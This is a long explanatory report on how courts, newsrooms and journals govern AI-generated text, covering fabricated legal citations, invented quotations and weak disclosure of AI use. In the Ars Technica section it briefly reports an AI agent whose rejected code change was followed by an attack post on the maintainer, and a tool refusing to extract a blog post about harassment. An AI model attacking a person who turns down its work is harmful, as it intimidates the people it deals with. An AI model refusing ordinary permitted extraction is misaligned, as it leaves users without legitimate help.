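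### Which lawyers get caught

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, used Charlotin's data to study which lawyers submit filings with AI errors. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* covers 114 American cases, decided between June 2023 and October 2025, in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused. Pfefferkorn read the orders and looked up the size of each lawyer's firm. Of the 129 firms and offices, 65 were solo practices and 51 had two to 25 lawyers, together 90% of the total. Only two had more than 1,000 lawyers. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible in 56% of the cases and defence lawyers in 31%. Only 34 cases named the AI tool, and about half of those involved ChatGPT.

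Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, so they would fill most of the list even if every lawyer were equally likely to file an invented case. The 90% is therefore not a measure of carelessness in small firms.

Pfefferkorn's account of why lawyers file AI-tainted briefs is still useful for judging certification rules. The lawyers in these cases struggled with heavy caseloads, unreliable co-counsel and assistants, and illness or caring duties at home. A certification rule doesn't give such lawyers any more time to check their work, and a solo practitioner has no colleague to hand the brief to. Pfefferkorn suggests that solving the problem might take compulsory training and a declaration, in every case in every court, that the lawyer understands AI's unreliability. Even then, she expects some lawyers to "dutifully certify" that they understand,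 then file an AI-tainted brief anyway.

### Lawyers who had signed or been warned

Most lawyers caught citing invented cases in federal civil filings have, in a sense, already broken a certification rule, because signing a filing certifies under Rule 11 that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry. This doesn't show that signatures are useless, since the data leave out lawyers who checked because they had to sign and removed an invented case before filing.

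In some cases, a lawyer's signature on a filing does not mean the lawyer has reviewed it. National Law Review's *Three Strikes and You're Out* describes *LiveVideo*, a lawsuit in the Southern District of New York. In August 2025, Magistrate Judge Moses found that papers bearing the typed signature of the plaintiff's lawyer contained an AI tool's remark offering "a revised and more coherent version of the text". The lawyer had let other people use his electronic filing credentials to submit papers he had not written, reviewed or authorised.

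The following month Judge Ho fined the lawyer, referred him to the court's grievance committee and restricted further motions. The plaintiff filed a flurry of motions anyway. Ho found that nearly all of them showed signs of AI fabrication, including invented cases and leftover prompts. The lawyer admitted that he had not prepared, reviewed or filed at least one of them. The plaintiff's brief opposing the next round of sanctions, in April 2026, also cited invented cases.

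In May 2025, the Southern District of Texas issued a court-wide standing order that cautioned lawyers and self-represented people against using AI without checking its output. In July, one of its judges, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied. She complained that her busy division has "scant resources to spare" for hunting down AI citations, according to Bloomberg Government. The order may have come too late to influence the lawyer, who was sanctioned only two months later.

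Other judges have written a review rule for one offender. Charlotin's list and the law firm articles on these cases describe several.

| Case | What the court ordered |
|---|---|
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, Ninth Circuit | Two lawyers to certify their AI use for two years, after a $2,500 penalty and a six-month suspension each |
| *Parker v. Labat*, Northern District of Georgia | A lawyer to file a sworn statement with every document that he or she personally checked all citations and quotations |
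| *Thornton v. Flathead County*, Montana | A self-represented plaintiff to file a hard copy of the source for every authority cited |
| *Xiong v. Becerra*, Eastern District of California | A lawyer to have staff read the transcript in which the judge discussed the errors |

The Ninth Circuit case shows why the judges wanted a personal check. According to Duane Morris' *AI Drafting And Junior Lawyer Training* (2026), unlicensed law graduates had gathered the authorities, and their supervising lawyers acknowledged that they did not ordinarily verify the citations. Only the Montana order gives the court something to examine besides a promise. Charlotin records it as an order against someone without a lawyer, for whom printing every case may be a burden.

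Judge Arun Subramanian of the Southern District of New York took a lighter approach in *Hill v. Foundation Media* in September 2026. After noticing suspicious quotations and a suspicious citation in a brief, he ordered lead counsel to say whether they came from unchecked AI use. Lawyers would find it harder to answer a question about particular lines in a filed brief with a stock sentence than to complete a certificate that way. He imposed no sanction but called the episode a "wakeup call" and told lead counsel to confirm that every citation, quotation and legal proposition had been double-checked.

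### Do sanctions deter?

Sanctions have grown heavier. In April 2025 a New York magistrate judge, Lee Dunst, put the usual range at $1,500 to $5,000. That December, a federal judge in Oregon imposed much heavier sanctions in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a family dispute over a winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers had put 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations into three briefs over five months. When the fakes came to light, the lawyers did not explain themselves and offered only to file a correction if the other side sought sanctions. The court struck the briefs and fined the lead lawyer $15,500. It also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims, because one of the clients may have helped to produce the fake citations. Vaquill puts the total, including the other side's fees, at $110,204.38, the largest figure for an American lawyer in the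 database.

The same federal court dealt quite differently with a firm that had put two AI-generated fake citations in a brief but promptly admitted it and took steps that satisfied the judge. In *Fletcher* and *Lnu*, the appeals courts also said that more candour might have earned a lighter penalty. This gives lawyers a good reason to admit mistakes once they are caught, but it does less to make them check beforehand.

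In the New York trademark case described earlier, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, the lawyer kept filing unchecked work after the judge intervened. In June 2025 he filed the brief with 14 invented cases. Judge Failla ordered him to explain, and his reply, which seemed to be AI-written, contained a false citation. Days before his hearing, he submitted a proposed reply brief with another nonexistent case. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) quotes Failla's finding that he "was not dissuaded by court orders or the threat of sanctions". In February 2026 she entered the default judgment against his client. Greenberg Traurig notes that she had to find bad faith to impose sanctions on her own initiative, and that she found he either knew his cases were baseless or avoided finding out.

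Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared in more than one case, one of them in four cases within 30 days. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a pair of lawyers who made AI errors in three district courts. Most repeat offences like these are poor evidence of weak deterrence, because courts usually take months to punish a bad filing (eight months in *Flycatcher*). The lawyer with four cases in 30 days more likely filed the briefs before any judge objected than ignored a fine.

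*Flycatcher* and *LiveVideo* are better evidence, since the errors continued after a direct warning in one and after a sanction in the other, but both cases are unusual. Ho found that *LiveVideo* was part of a yearslong pattern of bad-faith litigation, and a certification rule is unlikely to change the behavior of someone who ignores an injunction. Five repeat offenders among the hundred or more lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample would suggest that most do not reoffend, or at least that nobody caught them again before October 2025, which was only a few months later for many of them.

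Sanctions may not deter other lawyers, because the likely cost to a careless one is fairly small. Of the 587 American lawyer entries that Vaquill counted, 158 carry a payment of more than $1, and the median is $3,000. If one brief in ten with an invented case ends in a published decision (nobody knows the true figure), and the median is a rough stand-in for the average, the expected payment per such brief is 0.1 × 158/587 × $3,000, or about $80. A few very large awards would raise that, and a public opinion with the lawyer's name on it may hurt more than the money. But a lawyer who thinks only of the fine might well decide that an hour of checking costs more.

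### Errors in judges' own orders

Two federal judges withdrew AI-tainted rulings in 2025, although both had chambers rules that should have prevented such rulings. According to the judges' letters, which the Senate Judiciary Committee released, an intern broke Judge Neals's ban on generative AI, and Judge Wingate's order was issued without the usual review.

The two rules failed in different ways. A ban can make people less watchful, because a reviewer who believes nobody in the office uses AI has no special reason to suspect an invented case. In Wingate's chambers, the review might have worked if someone had done it, but nothing stopped the order from being docketed first. Neither judge had signed anything like the certificates that some other judges require from lawyers, and Rule 11 does not cover what judges write.

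Charlotin names a judge as the AI user in a January 2026 case from the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India, which involved four invented authorities. That November, the American judge William Matthewman wrote in *Judges On AI* (Matthewman, 2026) that it would be "a very bad day indeed" for a judge to discover such errors in an order already entered, and he urged judges to vet how their staff use AI.

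The Federal Court of Canada has also set rules for itself, in its *Interim Principles and Guidelines on the Court's Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It will not use AI to make its judgments without first consulting the public. It also promises to make judges and law clerks "aware of the need to verify" AI output, which is weaker than promising that they will verify it. The court may soon need a firmer commitment. Crampton told Schmitz in 2025 that it was exploring AI for bench memos, the summaries that clerks write to prepare a judge for a hearing, because the clerks were "already maxed out". In early pilots, judges preferred the AI's memo to the clerk's in almost a quarter of cases. The same clerks would presumably have to check the AI's memos.

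### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have compared filings in courts that have AI orders with filings in courts that do not. In a fairly simple design, researchers would randomly sample filings from before and after the orders in courts that issued them, and filings from the same months in courts that issued none. They would look up every citation and calculate the number of fabricated ones per thousand filings. They should also count the filings with at least one fabricated citation, since a single brief like the one in *Flycatcher* would add 14 to the total.

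The courts without orders are needed because AI use is rising everywhere. In this table all the figures are invented.

| Filings with a fabricated citation, per thousand | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts that issued an order | 4 | 6 | +2 |
| Courts that issued none | 4 | 10 | +6 |

estimated effect of the order = (6 − 4) − (10 − 4) = −4 per thousand

The number of cases can rise even when an order works quite well. In the first row, the problem grew by half, but without the order it would probably have grown by 150%.

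Because fabricated citations are rare, researchers would need about 11,700 filings in each of the four groups, or about 47,000 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size at the 5% significance level. They would need more if the same lawyers filed many of them. Software can do the first lookup, so the study would be laborious but feasible.

The results could still be misleading. Judges often write an order just after a bad experience, when their "before" figure is unusually high and would tend to fall anyway. Lawyers also work in several courts, and one who learns to check every cited case for one judge may do the same for the next. The order would then look less effective than it is, because the comparison group would improve too.

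Fabricated citations could also become rarer because lawyers stopped using AI, as Maura Grossman predicted, and not because they checked more. If wrong page numbers became rarer too, that might suggest more checking, because lawyers who start opening every cited case will correct some of these errors, while those who only stop using AI will keep making them.

The Tenth Circuit's rule takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a study could compare its briefs from 2026 with later ones. The Fifth Circuit, which considered a certificate and rejected it, could serve as a comparison group. A study inside one court would be even better. Wang requires a certificate in Colorado, and if the court assigns cases to its district judges at random, the certificate requirement should be the main difference between her cases and those of colleagues without such an order.

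## What do newsrooms require, and what happened when their AI rules were broken?

Journalists who publish invented quotations answer mainly to their own editors, whereas lawyers who file invented cases answer to a judge. The Columbia Journalism Review's *How to Develop AI Guidelines* (2026) notes that news organisations have had to set their own rules for AI.

### What the policies ask for

Some newsrooms ban AI. Crikey, an Australian news site, prohibits it in its articles. The Michigan Daily, a student newspaper, calls generative AI "unacceptable in all circumstances" for producing content, and its editors can fire anyone who uses it. Ars Technica, a technology news site, allows AI-generated material only as a clearly labeled demonstration. Editors can enforce these bans only if they can tell when a writer has used AI.

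Other newsrooms allow AI and hold people responsible for the result. The *AI Editorial Policy* (2025) of The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, makes writers, editors, producers and the art team responsible for everything they publish. According to OpenNews, which supports people who build technology in newsrooms, the Guardian hopes to use AI only where it improves the work, such as suggesting corrections or helping journalists analyze data. Shared responsibility establishes who is to blame for an error, but unless the policy also assigns the checking, a reporter and an editor can each assume that the other has compared a quotation with the recording.

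*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) quotes a policy that requires journalists to tell their audience about the use of AI and its limitations, and to verify AI-generated content "for accuracy and factuality" before using it in their reporting. The quoted passage does not specify what they should check the content against, so a reporter could ask a second chatbot and believe that this was enough.

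Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), which the journalism institute wrote for other newsrooms to adapt, is looser. It says journalists "strive to verify" whatever AI material readers see. It also lets a newsroom publish some AI output, such as a chatbot's replies, without prior human review, as long as the tool has safeguards and uses verified material, and the editorial team monitors it regularly. Editors can't read a chatbot's replies before readers do, so a newsroom that offers one has to rely on checks made before and after it replies.

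Russell and colleagues looked for public AI policies at 200 American newspapers and found none at 186. Of the other 14, twelve allowed AI and two banned it. The researchers chose only newspapers where an AI detector had flagged an article, so the sample may leave out stricter ones. Some of the 186 may also have unpublished rules. The flagged articles at the two newspapers with bans do not prove that anyone broke the rules, since detectors make mistakes and AI-written passages can come from quoted press releases.

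### Ars Technica: quotations that nobody compared with the source

On 13 February 2026, Ars Technica published a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular Python plotting library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from what he took to be an AI agent, and a post attacking him then appeared on the agent's website. The story attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog, but 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the blog did not contain them. One of the quotations was about how hard it would become to separate human intent from machine output.

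Benj Edwards, the site's senior AI reporter, who co-wrote the story, took responsibility in a statement that Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* prints in full. He was working from bed with a fever, adding material from Shambaugh's post to the previous day's draft. He tried an experimental AI tool meant to extract passages word for word. The tool refused because the post described harassment, so he pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why. He ended up with a paraphrase, copied it into his notes as Shambaugh's own words, and did not check it against the blog before using it.

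The site's rules gave Edwards little help in avoiding his mistake. Ars Technica's *Editor’s Note* (2026) cites the ban on unlabelled AI-generated material and adds that direct quotations must always reflect what a source said. Edwards was using AI to find a source's words, not to write the story, and he maintained that the text was human-written and that the site had always respected its ban. The note sets a standard for quotations in the finished article but doesn't require reporters to check them against the source. Checking would have taken a few minutes, because the blog post was only a couple of pages long.

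Kyle Orland, the second author, did not act as a second reviewer. Edwards wrote that Orland had trusted him to provide accurate quotations and had no role in the error. Orland said that, to his knowledge at the time of publication, he had always followed the site's rule. Neither Edwards's statement nor the editor's note mentions an editor comparing the quotations with the blog.

In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had failed to open his blog, which blocks AI tools, and had made up plausible quotations instead. Edwards said ChatGPT had the full text and still got the wording wrong. A chatbot's output therefore needs checking even when it has been given the right document.

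Shambaugh and readers, including some in the site's own community, noticed the false quotations. Ars Technica pulled the story the same day, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised on 15 February. He wrote that a review of recent work had found no other cases. Harrison Dupré confirmed in *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI Controversy Involving Fabricated Quotes* that Edwards had lost his job by the end of the month. The site also promised readers a guide to how it uses AI. The notice that Harrison Dupré quotes mentions "appropriate internal steps" but describes no new check on quotations.

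### Mediahuis: a writer who trusted his summaries

Peter Vandermeersch edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and later ran the Irish division of its owner, Mediahuis. He then became the group's first "Journalism and Society" fellow and wrote a newsletter about journalism. In March 2026 Mediahuis suspended him for using fabricated quotes produced by AI. According to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*, he said he had summarised reports with tools such as ChatGPT and Perplexity and trusted the summaries to be accurate.

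CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) describes one post affected by this, about a special issue on the future of journalism. The post quoted eight commentators, academics and journalists who did not appear in the issue, including the CJR article's author. Vandermeersch said he had wrongly turned paraphrases into quotations, but the author replies that there was nothing to paraphrase, because the statements did not exist.

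If Vandermeersch worked only from the summaries, rereading them would not have shown him that a quotation was invented. He needed to check the original issue, where a search for any of the eight names would have found nothing.

Gert Ysebaert, the group's chief executive, said that Mediahuis has strict rules on AI in which "diligence, human oversight and transparency are essential". He did not specify in that statement who should have overseen Vandermeersch. CJR and The Journal describe posts on his personal newsletter, while Desmarais (2026), in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes*, says that he wrote the articles for two Mediahuis websites. If he published them himself, he was the only person overseeing his use of AI. If editors handled them, they repeatedly let through fabricated quotations, which the investigation found in 15 of 53 pieces.

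Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelancer, became suspicious of the post about the special issue and contacted CJR early in March. NRC then reported that seven of the people quoted had confirmed they never made the statements. Mediahuis owns NRC, so the company's own journalists helped expose the breach, but they did so as reporters investigating a public figure, not as his editors.

### Crikey: a banned tool and no reported error

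Also in March 2026, Crikey removed four articles by Jo Tarnawsky, a former chief of staff to Australia's deputy prime minister. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI, had said on LinkedIn that AI wrote much of the latest one, about ethical influence. The next day Crikey's editor-in-chief, Sophie Black, announced that the contributor had confirmed using AI in some aspects of the article's production. Tarnawsky said she had used ChatGPT to proofread, to "sense check", and to suggest subheadings and sometimes better phrasing, but not to write the article.

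*AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of incidents in the trade publication Press Gazette, gives the fullest account of why the ban failed. Crikey did not send Tarnawsky its editorial guidelines before she submitted the article, and Black admitted that it should have. Nobody noticed the AI use during editing, and Black said the site needed better ways to catch such problems before publication.

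The account mentions no invented quotation or factual mistake in the four articles. They are evidence that a contributor broke a ban, possibly without knowing about it, but they do not show whether she or her editors checked the facts. The Saturday Paper, another Australian publication that does not allow AI in its journalism, by contrast kept the same writer's article online and added a note that she had made limited use of ChatGPT for research and as a thesaurus.

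A newsroom can easily close the first of Crikey's gaps. The Austin Chronicle (2026) adopted an AI policy in September that new staff, interns and contributors must agree to, and it changed its public submission forms to discourage generative AI in readers' letters. Contributors learn of the rule when they agree to it, but editors still have no way to see whether they follow it.

### Who finds the errors

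Outsiders reported the problem in all three cases, if a freelancer and a sister newspaper count as outsiders at Mediahuis. Tobitt's list, last updated in April 2026, allows a rough test of whether this is usual. One of its twelve entries concerns gaming sites whose owner deliberately replaced staff with AI writers. In the other eleven, a publisher was embarrassed by what it had printed or nearly printed. The list omits both Ars Technica and Mediahuis.

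| Who first raised the problem | Entries | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, after publication | 7 | *New York Times* book review; Crikey; the *Guardian* and three others (one freelancer); Business Insider essays; fake experts in British and American media; *Sports Illustrated*; CNET |
| The publisher's own editors, after publication | 1 | Mississippi Free Press |
| The publisher's own editors, before publication | 1 | The Grind |
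| Both | 1 | Articles under the name Margaux Blanchard: *Wired* acted on its own suspicion, other titles after press enquiries |
| Not stated | 1 | Summer reading list in the *Chicago Sun-Times* and *Philadelphia Inquirer* |

The outsiders include a reader who noticed that a *New York Times* book review resembled one in the *Guardian*. An AI tool had added material from the *Guardian* review to the reviewer's draft, and he failed to remove it. Several others were journalists at rival publications. Press Gazette exposed some of these cases itself, which probably makes outside discovery look more common on its list than it is.

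Errors that editors catch before publication also rarely leave a public trace. The Grind, a Toronto magazine, is on the list because its editors delayed a whole issue and explained why. An editor who cuts one invented quotation has no reason to announce it. Suppose, with invented figures, that writers submit 100 fabricated quotations, editors remove 90 before publication, and of the ten that get through, outsiders find five and editors find one. A list of public incidents would show five found by outsiders and one by editors, although editors had caught 91 of the 96 that were found. The list therefore shows how published errors come to light, but it can't show how good editors are at preventing them.

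In three cases, editors checked the content closely only after something outside the text made them suspicious. At the Mississippi Free Press, the opinion editor thought the AI-written column seemed ordinary until the author sent an invoice under a different name. He then found that the writer's social media links were dead, and he pulled three more columns that were waiting to run. *Wired* also acted after an unusual payment request. The Grind's editors began to worry when a writer who had described the interiors of two Toronto restaurants turned out to be outside Canada. When they asked their other writers for sources, some supplied fake phone numbers.

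In two of the incidents, reviews never took place. *Wired* said that its article did not get a proper fact-check or an edit by a senior editor, though first-time contributors should generally get both. The reading list, which included books that don't exist, came from King Features, a syndication company that bans AI-created content. A freelancer used AI without telling the company, and the *Sun-Times* then printed the list "without review from our editorial team".

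In November 2022, the personal finance team at CNET, a technology news site, began publishing short explainers drafted with an in-house AI tool. Editors generated the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After critics found errors in one explainer, the team audited all 77 it had published and corrected 41 of them (53%). The editor-in-chief said a small number needed substantial correction, while several had minor faults such as transposed digits, incomplete company names or vague wording.

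Human editors had already worked on these articles, and everyone on the team knew that AI had drafted them. The 53% is the share of approved articles that needed correcting. The editors' miss rate is unknown because nobody recorded how many errors they removed the first time. The tool also predates the current generation of models. Still, the case shows that editing an AI draft doesn't guarantee accuracy, and that a publisher that checks all its output can find errors that outside readers miss.

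### Politico: a union enforces the rule

In the cases so far, the publisher enforced its own policy after an embarrassment. At Politico, an American political news organisation, journalists instead enforced a review rule against their management. Their union, the PEN Guild, ratified its first contract in 2024. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), the contract requires 60 days' notice and good-faith bargaining before the company introduces AI tools that materially affect jobs. It also requires any AI used in newsgathering to follow Politico's ethical standards and have human oversight.

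The dispute concerned two products. Live Summaries ran on the homepage during the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate. Capitol AI Report-Builder produced 500-word policy reports for paying subscribers, with citations to articles by Politico's journalists. The union first filed grievances in August 2024, then took the case to arbitration, in which a neutral person decides whether either side has broken the contract.

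Roush (2025), in *Politico editors say AI tests shouldn’t be held to editorial standards*, reports how Joe Schatz, the deputy editor-in-chief, defended management's position in testimony. Schatz conceded that he would not publish some of the Report-Builder's error-filled output as articles. But he argued that newsroom standards did not apply because the tool sat outside the newsroom, since product and engineering teams had built it and editorial staff did not review its output. If that argument had succeeded, a company could have avoided a human-oversight rule by not having people review the output.

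The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. The union says he found that the company had not given proper notice, that nobody had edited the Live Summaries before they appeared, and that the company left their errors uncorrected. The union also says he found that the Report-Builder's output contained "glaring errors" and had no editorial review. In a statement printed in *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025), Politico's chief executive and global editor-in-chief say that they respect the decision and will follow through on it. After months of further talks, the company agreed to close the Report-Builder and not to revive Live Summaries, as NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools* reports.

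The union succeeded partly because the breach was easy to prove. There was no reviewer, so nobody had to show that one had been careless. A contract would be harder to enforce if editors recorded reviews they had not done, and the union might then have to accuse its own members. Few journalists have this protection. In a Pew Research Center survey cited by CJR, only about one in six journalists at American news outlets belonged to a union in 2022.

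### How much AI text newspapers publish without saying so

Russell and colleagues, led from the University of Maryland, collected 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between 15 June and 15 September 2025. They ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. It flagged 17,059 articles, or about 9.1%, labelling 5.2% of the full set as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing. The rate was 1.7% at newspapers with a print circulation above 100,000 and 9.3% at smaller ones.

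The detector's errors matter at these low rates. Its maker, Pangram Labs, which employs some of the study's authors, reports that it wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news. Another study that the researchers cite found a rate of 0.08%. The researchers also ran the detector on 5,029 opinion pieces published before December 2022, when ChatGPT had only just been released, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate it would have wrongly flagged about 170 of the newspaper articles, which is only 1% of the 17,059 it flagged.

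The comparison with a second detector, GPTZero, is less reassuring. The researchers gave it 500 articles that Pangram had labelled human and 500 labelled AI-generated. GPTZero agreed on 490 of the human articles but only 392 of the AI-generated ones. The researchers attribute the gap to how the two tools treat mixed text. If GPTZero were right about all 108 disputed articles, and the same share of Pangram's other flags were wrong, the total would fall from 9.1% to about 7%.

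To measure disclosure, the researchers read 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper. Only seven told readers about AI use. Given the sample size, the true share among flagged articles is probably between about 2% and 7%. But 186 of the newspapers had no public AI policy, so most of the undisclosed articles broke no public rule. The result is good evidence of what readers are told, but it shows very little about whether journalists follow review rules.

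In a smaller test in the same study, the researchers checked 100 articles that Pangram had labelled AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled human-written for claims that were false or unfaithful to their sources. Of the articles labelled AI-generated, 41 contained at least one such claim, compared with five of those labelled human-written. Typical errors were invented quotations, wrong statistics and misdated events, all of which a person could have found by looking up the source. If the 41 articles were reviewed, the review did not remove these errors.

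The other 59 are harder to interpret, because an article without errors may have had a careful editor or a chatbot that made no mistakes. Not all of the gap between 41 and five can be attributed to missing checks on AI text. Small local newspapers use AI more and probably have fewer editors, so they might print more errors whether a person or a chatbot wrote the article.

In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, but only 0.7% of news articles. Most of the flagged opinion writers were occasional contributors, while the rate for veteran columnists was below 0.5%. The researchers suggest that guests generally lack the editorial processes and newsroom support that staff have. They recommend collecting a statement about AI use with each submission, so Tarnawsky would have been asked about hers before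 Crikey published her. They also want reporters to log their AI use as they write.

### Europe's exemption for reviewed text

Article 50(4) of the EU's AI Act requires publishers to label AI-written news unless it has undergone human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. A publisher that accepts full responsibility for an automated news feed must still label the text if nobody reviews it. If the article applied to the American cases, Politico's Live Summaries, which nobody edited, would have needed a label. CNET's 77 explainers probably would not have, because editors had worked on each one and the company took responsibility. More than half of them needed corrections, but the exemption does not depend on how well the review worked.

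The article does not say that the reviewer must be someone other than the person who used the AI. Vandermeersch published before the duty applied, but a writer in his position today might claim to have reviewed a text because he had read it through. The article also doesn't specify what record a publisher must keep to show that a review took place.

Publishers have a reason to prefer the exemption. Russell and colleagues cite research in which readers found news less credible after learning that a machine had written it, and a survey in which only 19% were comfortable reading AI-generated news. A label may therefore reduce readers' trust in a publisher, while a claim of review carries no such risk unless somebody asks for evidence. This gives a newsroom short of time an incentive to record a review even when someone barely glanced at the text.

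A European version of the Maryland audit could therefore count unlabelled AI articles, but it could not determine which ones were illegal. To establish a breach, a regulator would need evidence from inside the newsroom of who read the article before publication, and when.

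## Do authors disclose and check AI-written text when journals tell them to?

Journals have a more uniform rule on AI than courts or newsrooms. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) reports that the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors and the Committee on Publication Ethics, which many journals look to for guidance, issued guidelines in 2023 that bar AI from being listed as an author and require researchers to declare its use. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley then updated their own instructions. The ACM, a large computing society and publisher, also allows authors to use AI tools if they fully disclose that use (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026, *AI Disclosure with DAISY*).

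The third part of the common rule makes human authors responsible for everything in the paper. The *Journal of World Prehistory*, for example, holds them responsible for "even those parts produced by an AI tool".

Authors who disclose AI use usually have a place to do it, such as the methods section or the acknowledgements, and *Active Learning in Higher Education* gives them a template. They rarely have a place to record that they checked the AI's output, so an editor can't tell from the manuscript whether the author opened all of the references or none.

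### What happened in 5,114 journals

Two Peking University researchers, He and Bu, classified the AI policies of 5,114 journals in the top quarter of their fields in a standard citation ranking. In January 2025, about 70% had a policy: 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI writing, and two allowed it without mandatory disclosure. The researchers could not identify a policy for the other 1,529. One of the two permissive journals explained that its editors could not screen for AI use consistently. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure.

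The researchers then estimated how much AI-written text appeared in the abstracts of 5.2 million papers that these journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. Their method relies on chatbots using some adjectives much more often than people do. Suppose, with invented numbers, an adjective appears in 1% of human abstracts and 11% of AI-written ones. If it appears in 3% of a journal's abstracts, the best guess is that AI wrote 20% of them, because 80% of 1% plus 20% of 11% is 3%. He and Bu made this kind of estimate from all the adjectives at once. The method works for large groups of papers but can't show that any particular author used AI. Three other methods, including a commercial detector, showed similar trends.

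AI-written text increased sharply from 2023 in journals with and without AI policies. He and Bu compared monthly growth in the two groups and found no statistically significant difference (p = 0.72).

### Growth in AI writing is not a breach

This result is weak evidence of whether authors obey the rules, because 96.8% of the journals that require disclosure let authors use AI for writing and editing. An author who has ChatGPT rewrite an abstract and discloses it has complied. He and Bu acknowledge that these policies may be meant to regulate AI use rather than prevent it.

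The comparison is also too weak to show that policies had no effect on growth. Average monthly growth, measured in logarithms, was 0.042 in journals with policies and 0.059 in those without. If these are natural logarithms, AI text grew by about 66% a year in the first group and 103% in the second. That gap was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two groups grew equally fast. He and Bu also didn't know when each journal adopted its policy, so a journal that adopted one in December 2024 counts as having had it all along, although nearly all of its papers in the data came out earlier.

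### Seventy-six disclosures

Of the 75,172 papers published since 2023 that He and Bu examined in full text, 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025. For that quarter, they estimate that about 40 papers showed signs of AI use for every one that declared it. The estimate compares two rates, so it doesn't identify which papers should have disclosed AI use.

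About two-thirds of the 76 papers came from journals with AI policies, and about 70% of all the journals had such a policy. If about 70% of the sampled papers also came from journals with policies, authors were no more likely to disclose AI use where a journal had a policy.

The figure of 76 depends heavily on how the researchers searched. A program looked for phrases such as "ChatGPT" near words like "assisted", and a language model then judged whether each passage described help with writing. The count covers the methods and acknowledgements sections, but some journals ask for the statement elsewhere, including in the cover letter or submission system, which readers of the published paper never see. The sample contains only 4,513 papers from 2025, so the 0.43% represents at most about 20 papers.

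Other counts are higher. Authors declared AI use in up to 6% of submissions to *JAMA*'s family of medical journals. In *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions—Reply*, the researchers who made that count cite a similar rate at 49 BMJ Group journals. Ahmetoglu and colleagues cite a review of more than 2,000 articles on medical education.

| Papers counted | Share that declared AI use |
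|---|---|
| He and Bu's full texts, 2023 to 2025 | 0.1% |
| The same, first quarter of 2025 only | 0.43% |
| Medical education articles | About 2.5% |
| BMJ Group journals, 2024 | 5.7% |
| JAMA Network submissions | Up to 6% |

Even 6% is far below the 81% of researchers who said in a 2024 survey, also cited by Ahmetoglu and colleagues, that they used AI in some part of their research. But many of those uses need no declaration. Some publishers exempt language editing, and a researcher who used a chatbot only to find papers might not think it needs reporting. The gap is probably too large for these cases to explain fully, though nobody can say how much of the rest breaks a rule.

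The researchers who counted the *JAMA* disclosures suspect that authors disagree about what they should report. They were replying to Mahajan's letter, *Author AI Disclosure in JAMA Network Journal Submissions*, in which he or she asked whether scientists had ever agreed on what appropriate AI use is. In Bradford's article for *The Scientist*, Glynn, a critic of He and Bu's conclusions, blames the publishers, whose exemption for "light editing" has no clear boundary.

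Scholars also disagree about whether authors should have to disclose AI help with writing. Hosseini et al. (2025) argue that disclosure should be voluntary. A commentary in *Science Editor*, *Undeclared AI-Assisted Academic Writing as a Form of Research Misconduct*, classifies failing to disclose it as a kind of falsification. An author who treats disclosure as voluntary breaks the rules of a journal that requires it, even after checking every sentence.

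### Why authors keep quiet

Some authors may not disclose their AI use because they fear stigma. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) gives this explanation in its headline. He and Bu suggest it too, but they analysed papers and did not ask authors for their reasons. Ahmetoglu and colleagues review studies of how people feel about admitting AI use and how others respond. In one, people judged employees who used AI help to be less competent and less motivated than those who had help from a person. In another, authors who disclosed their AI use reported shame or unease. An author who expects reviewers to judge AI use harshly has a reason not to disclose it, especially when nobody is likely to find out.

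Some authors may also forget how they used AI. Ahmetoglu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people wrote and came up with ideas with or without AI, then tried a week later to remember which sentences and ideas had been their own. They made many mistakes, and made the most after tasks that mixed their own work with the AI's. Papers often take months to write, so an author who completes a disclosure statement on the day of submission may unintentionally leave out some uses of AI.

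To make disclosure easier, Ahmetoglu and colleagues built DAISY, a form that asks authors where they used AI and turns their answers into a statement. In a trial, 31 academic authors wrote one statement unaided and one with the form. The DAISY statements were 127 characters longer on average and covered more of the details that a complete disclosure should contain. Authors were no less comfortable with the DAISY statements, and they preferred a version of the form that let them edit the statement.

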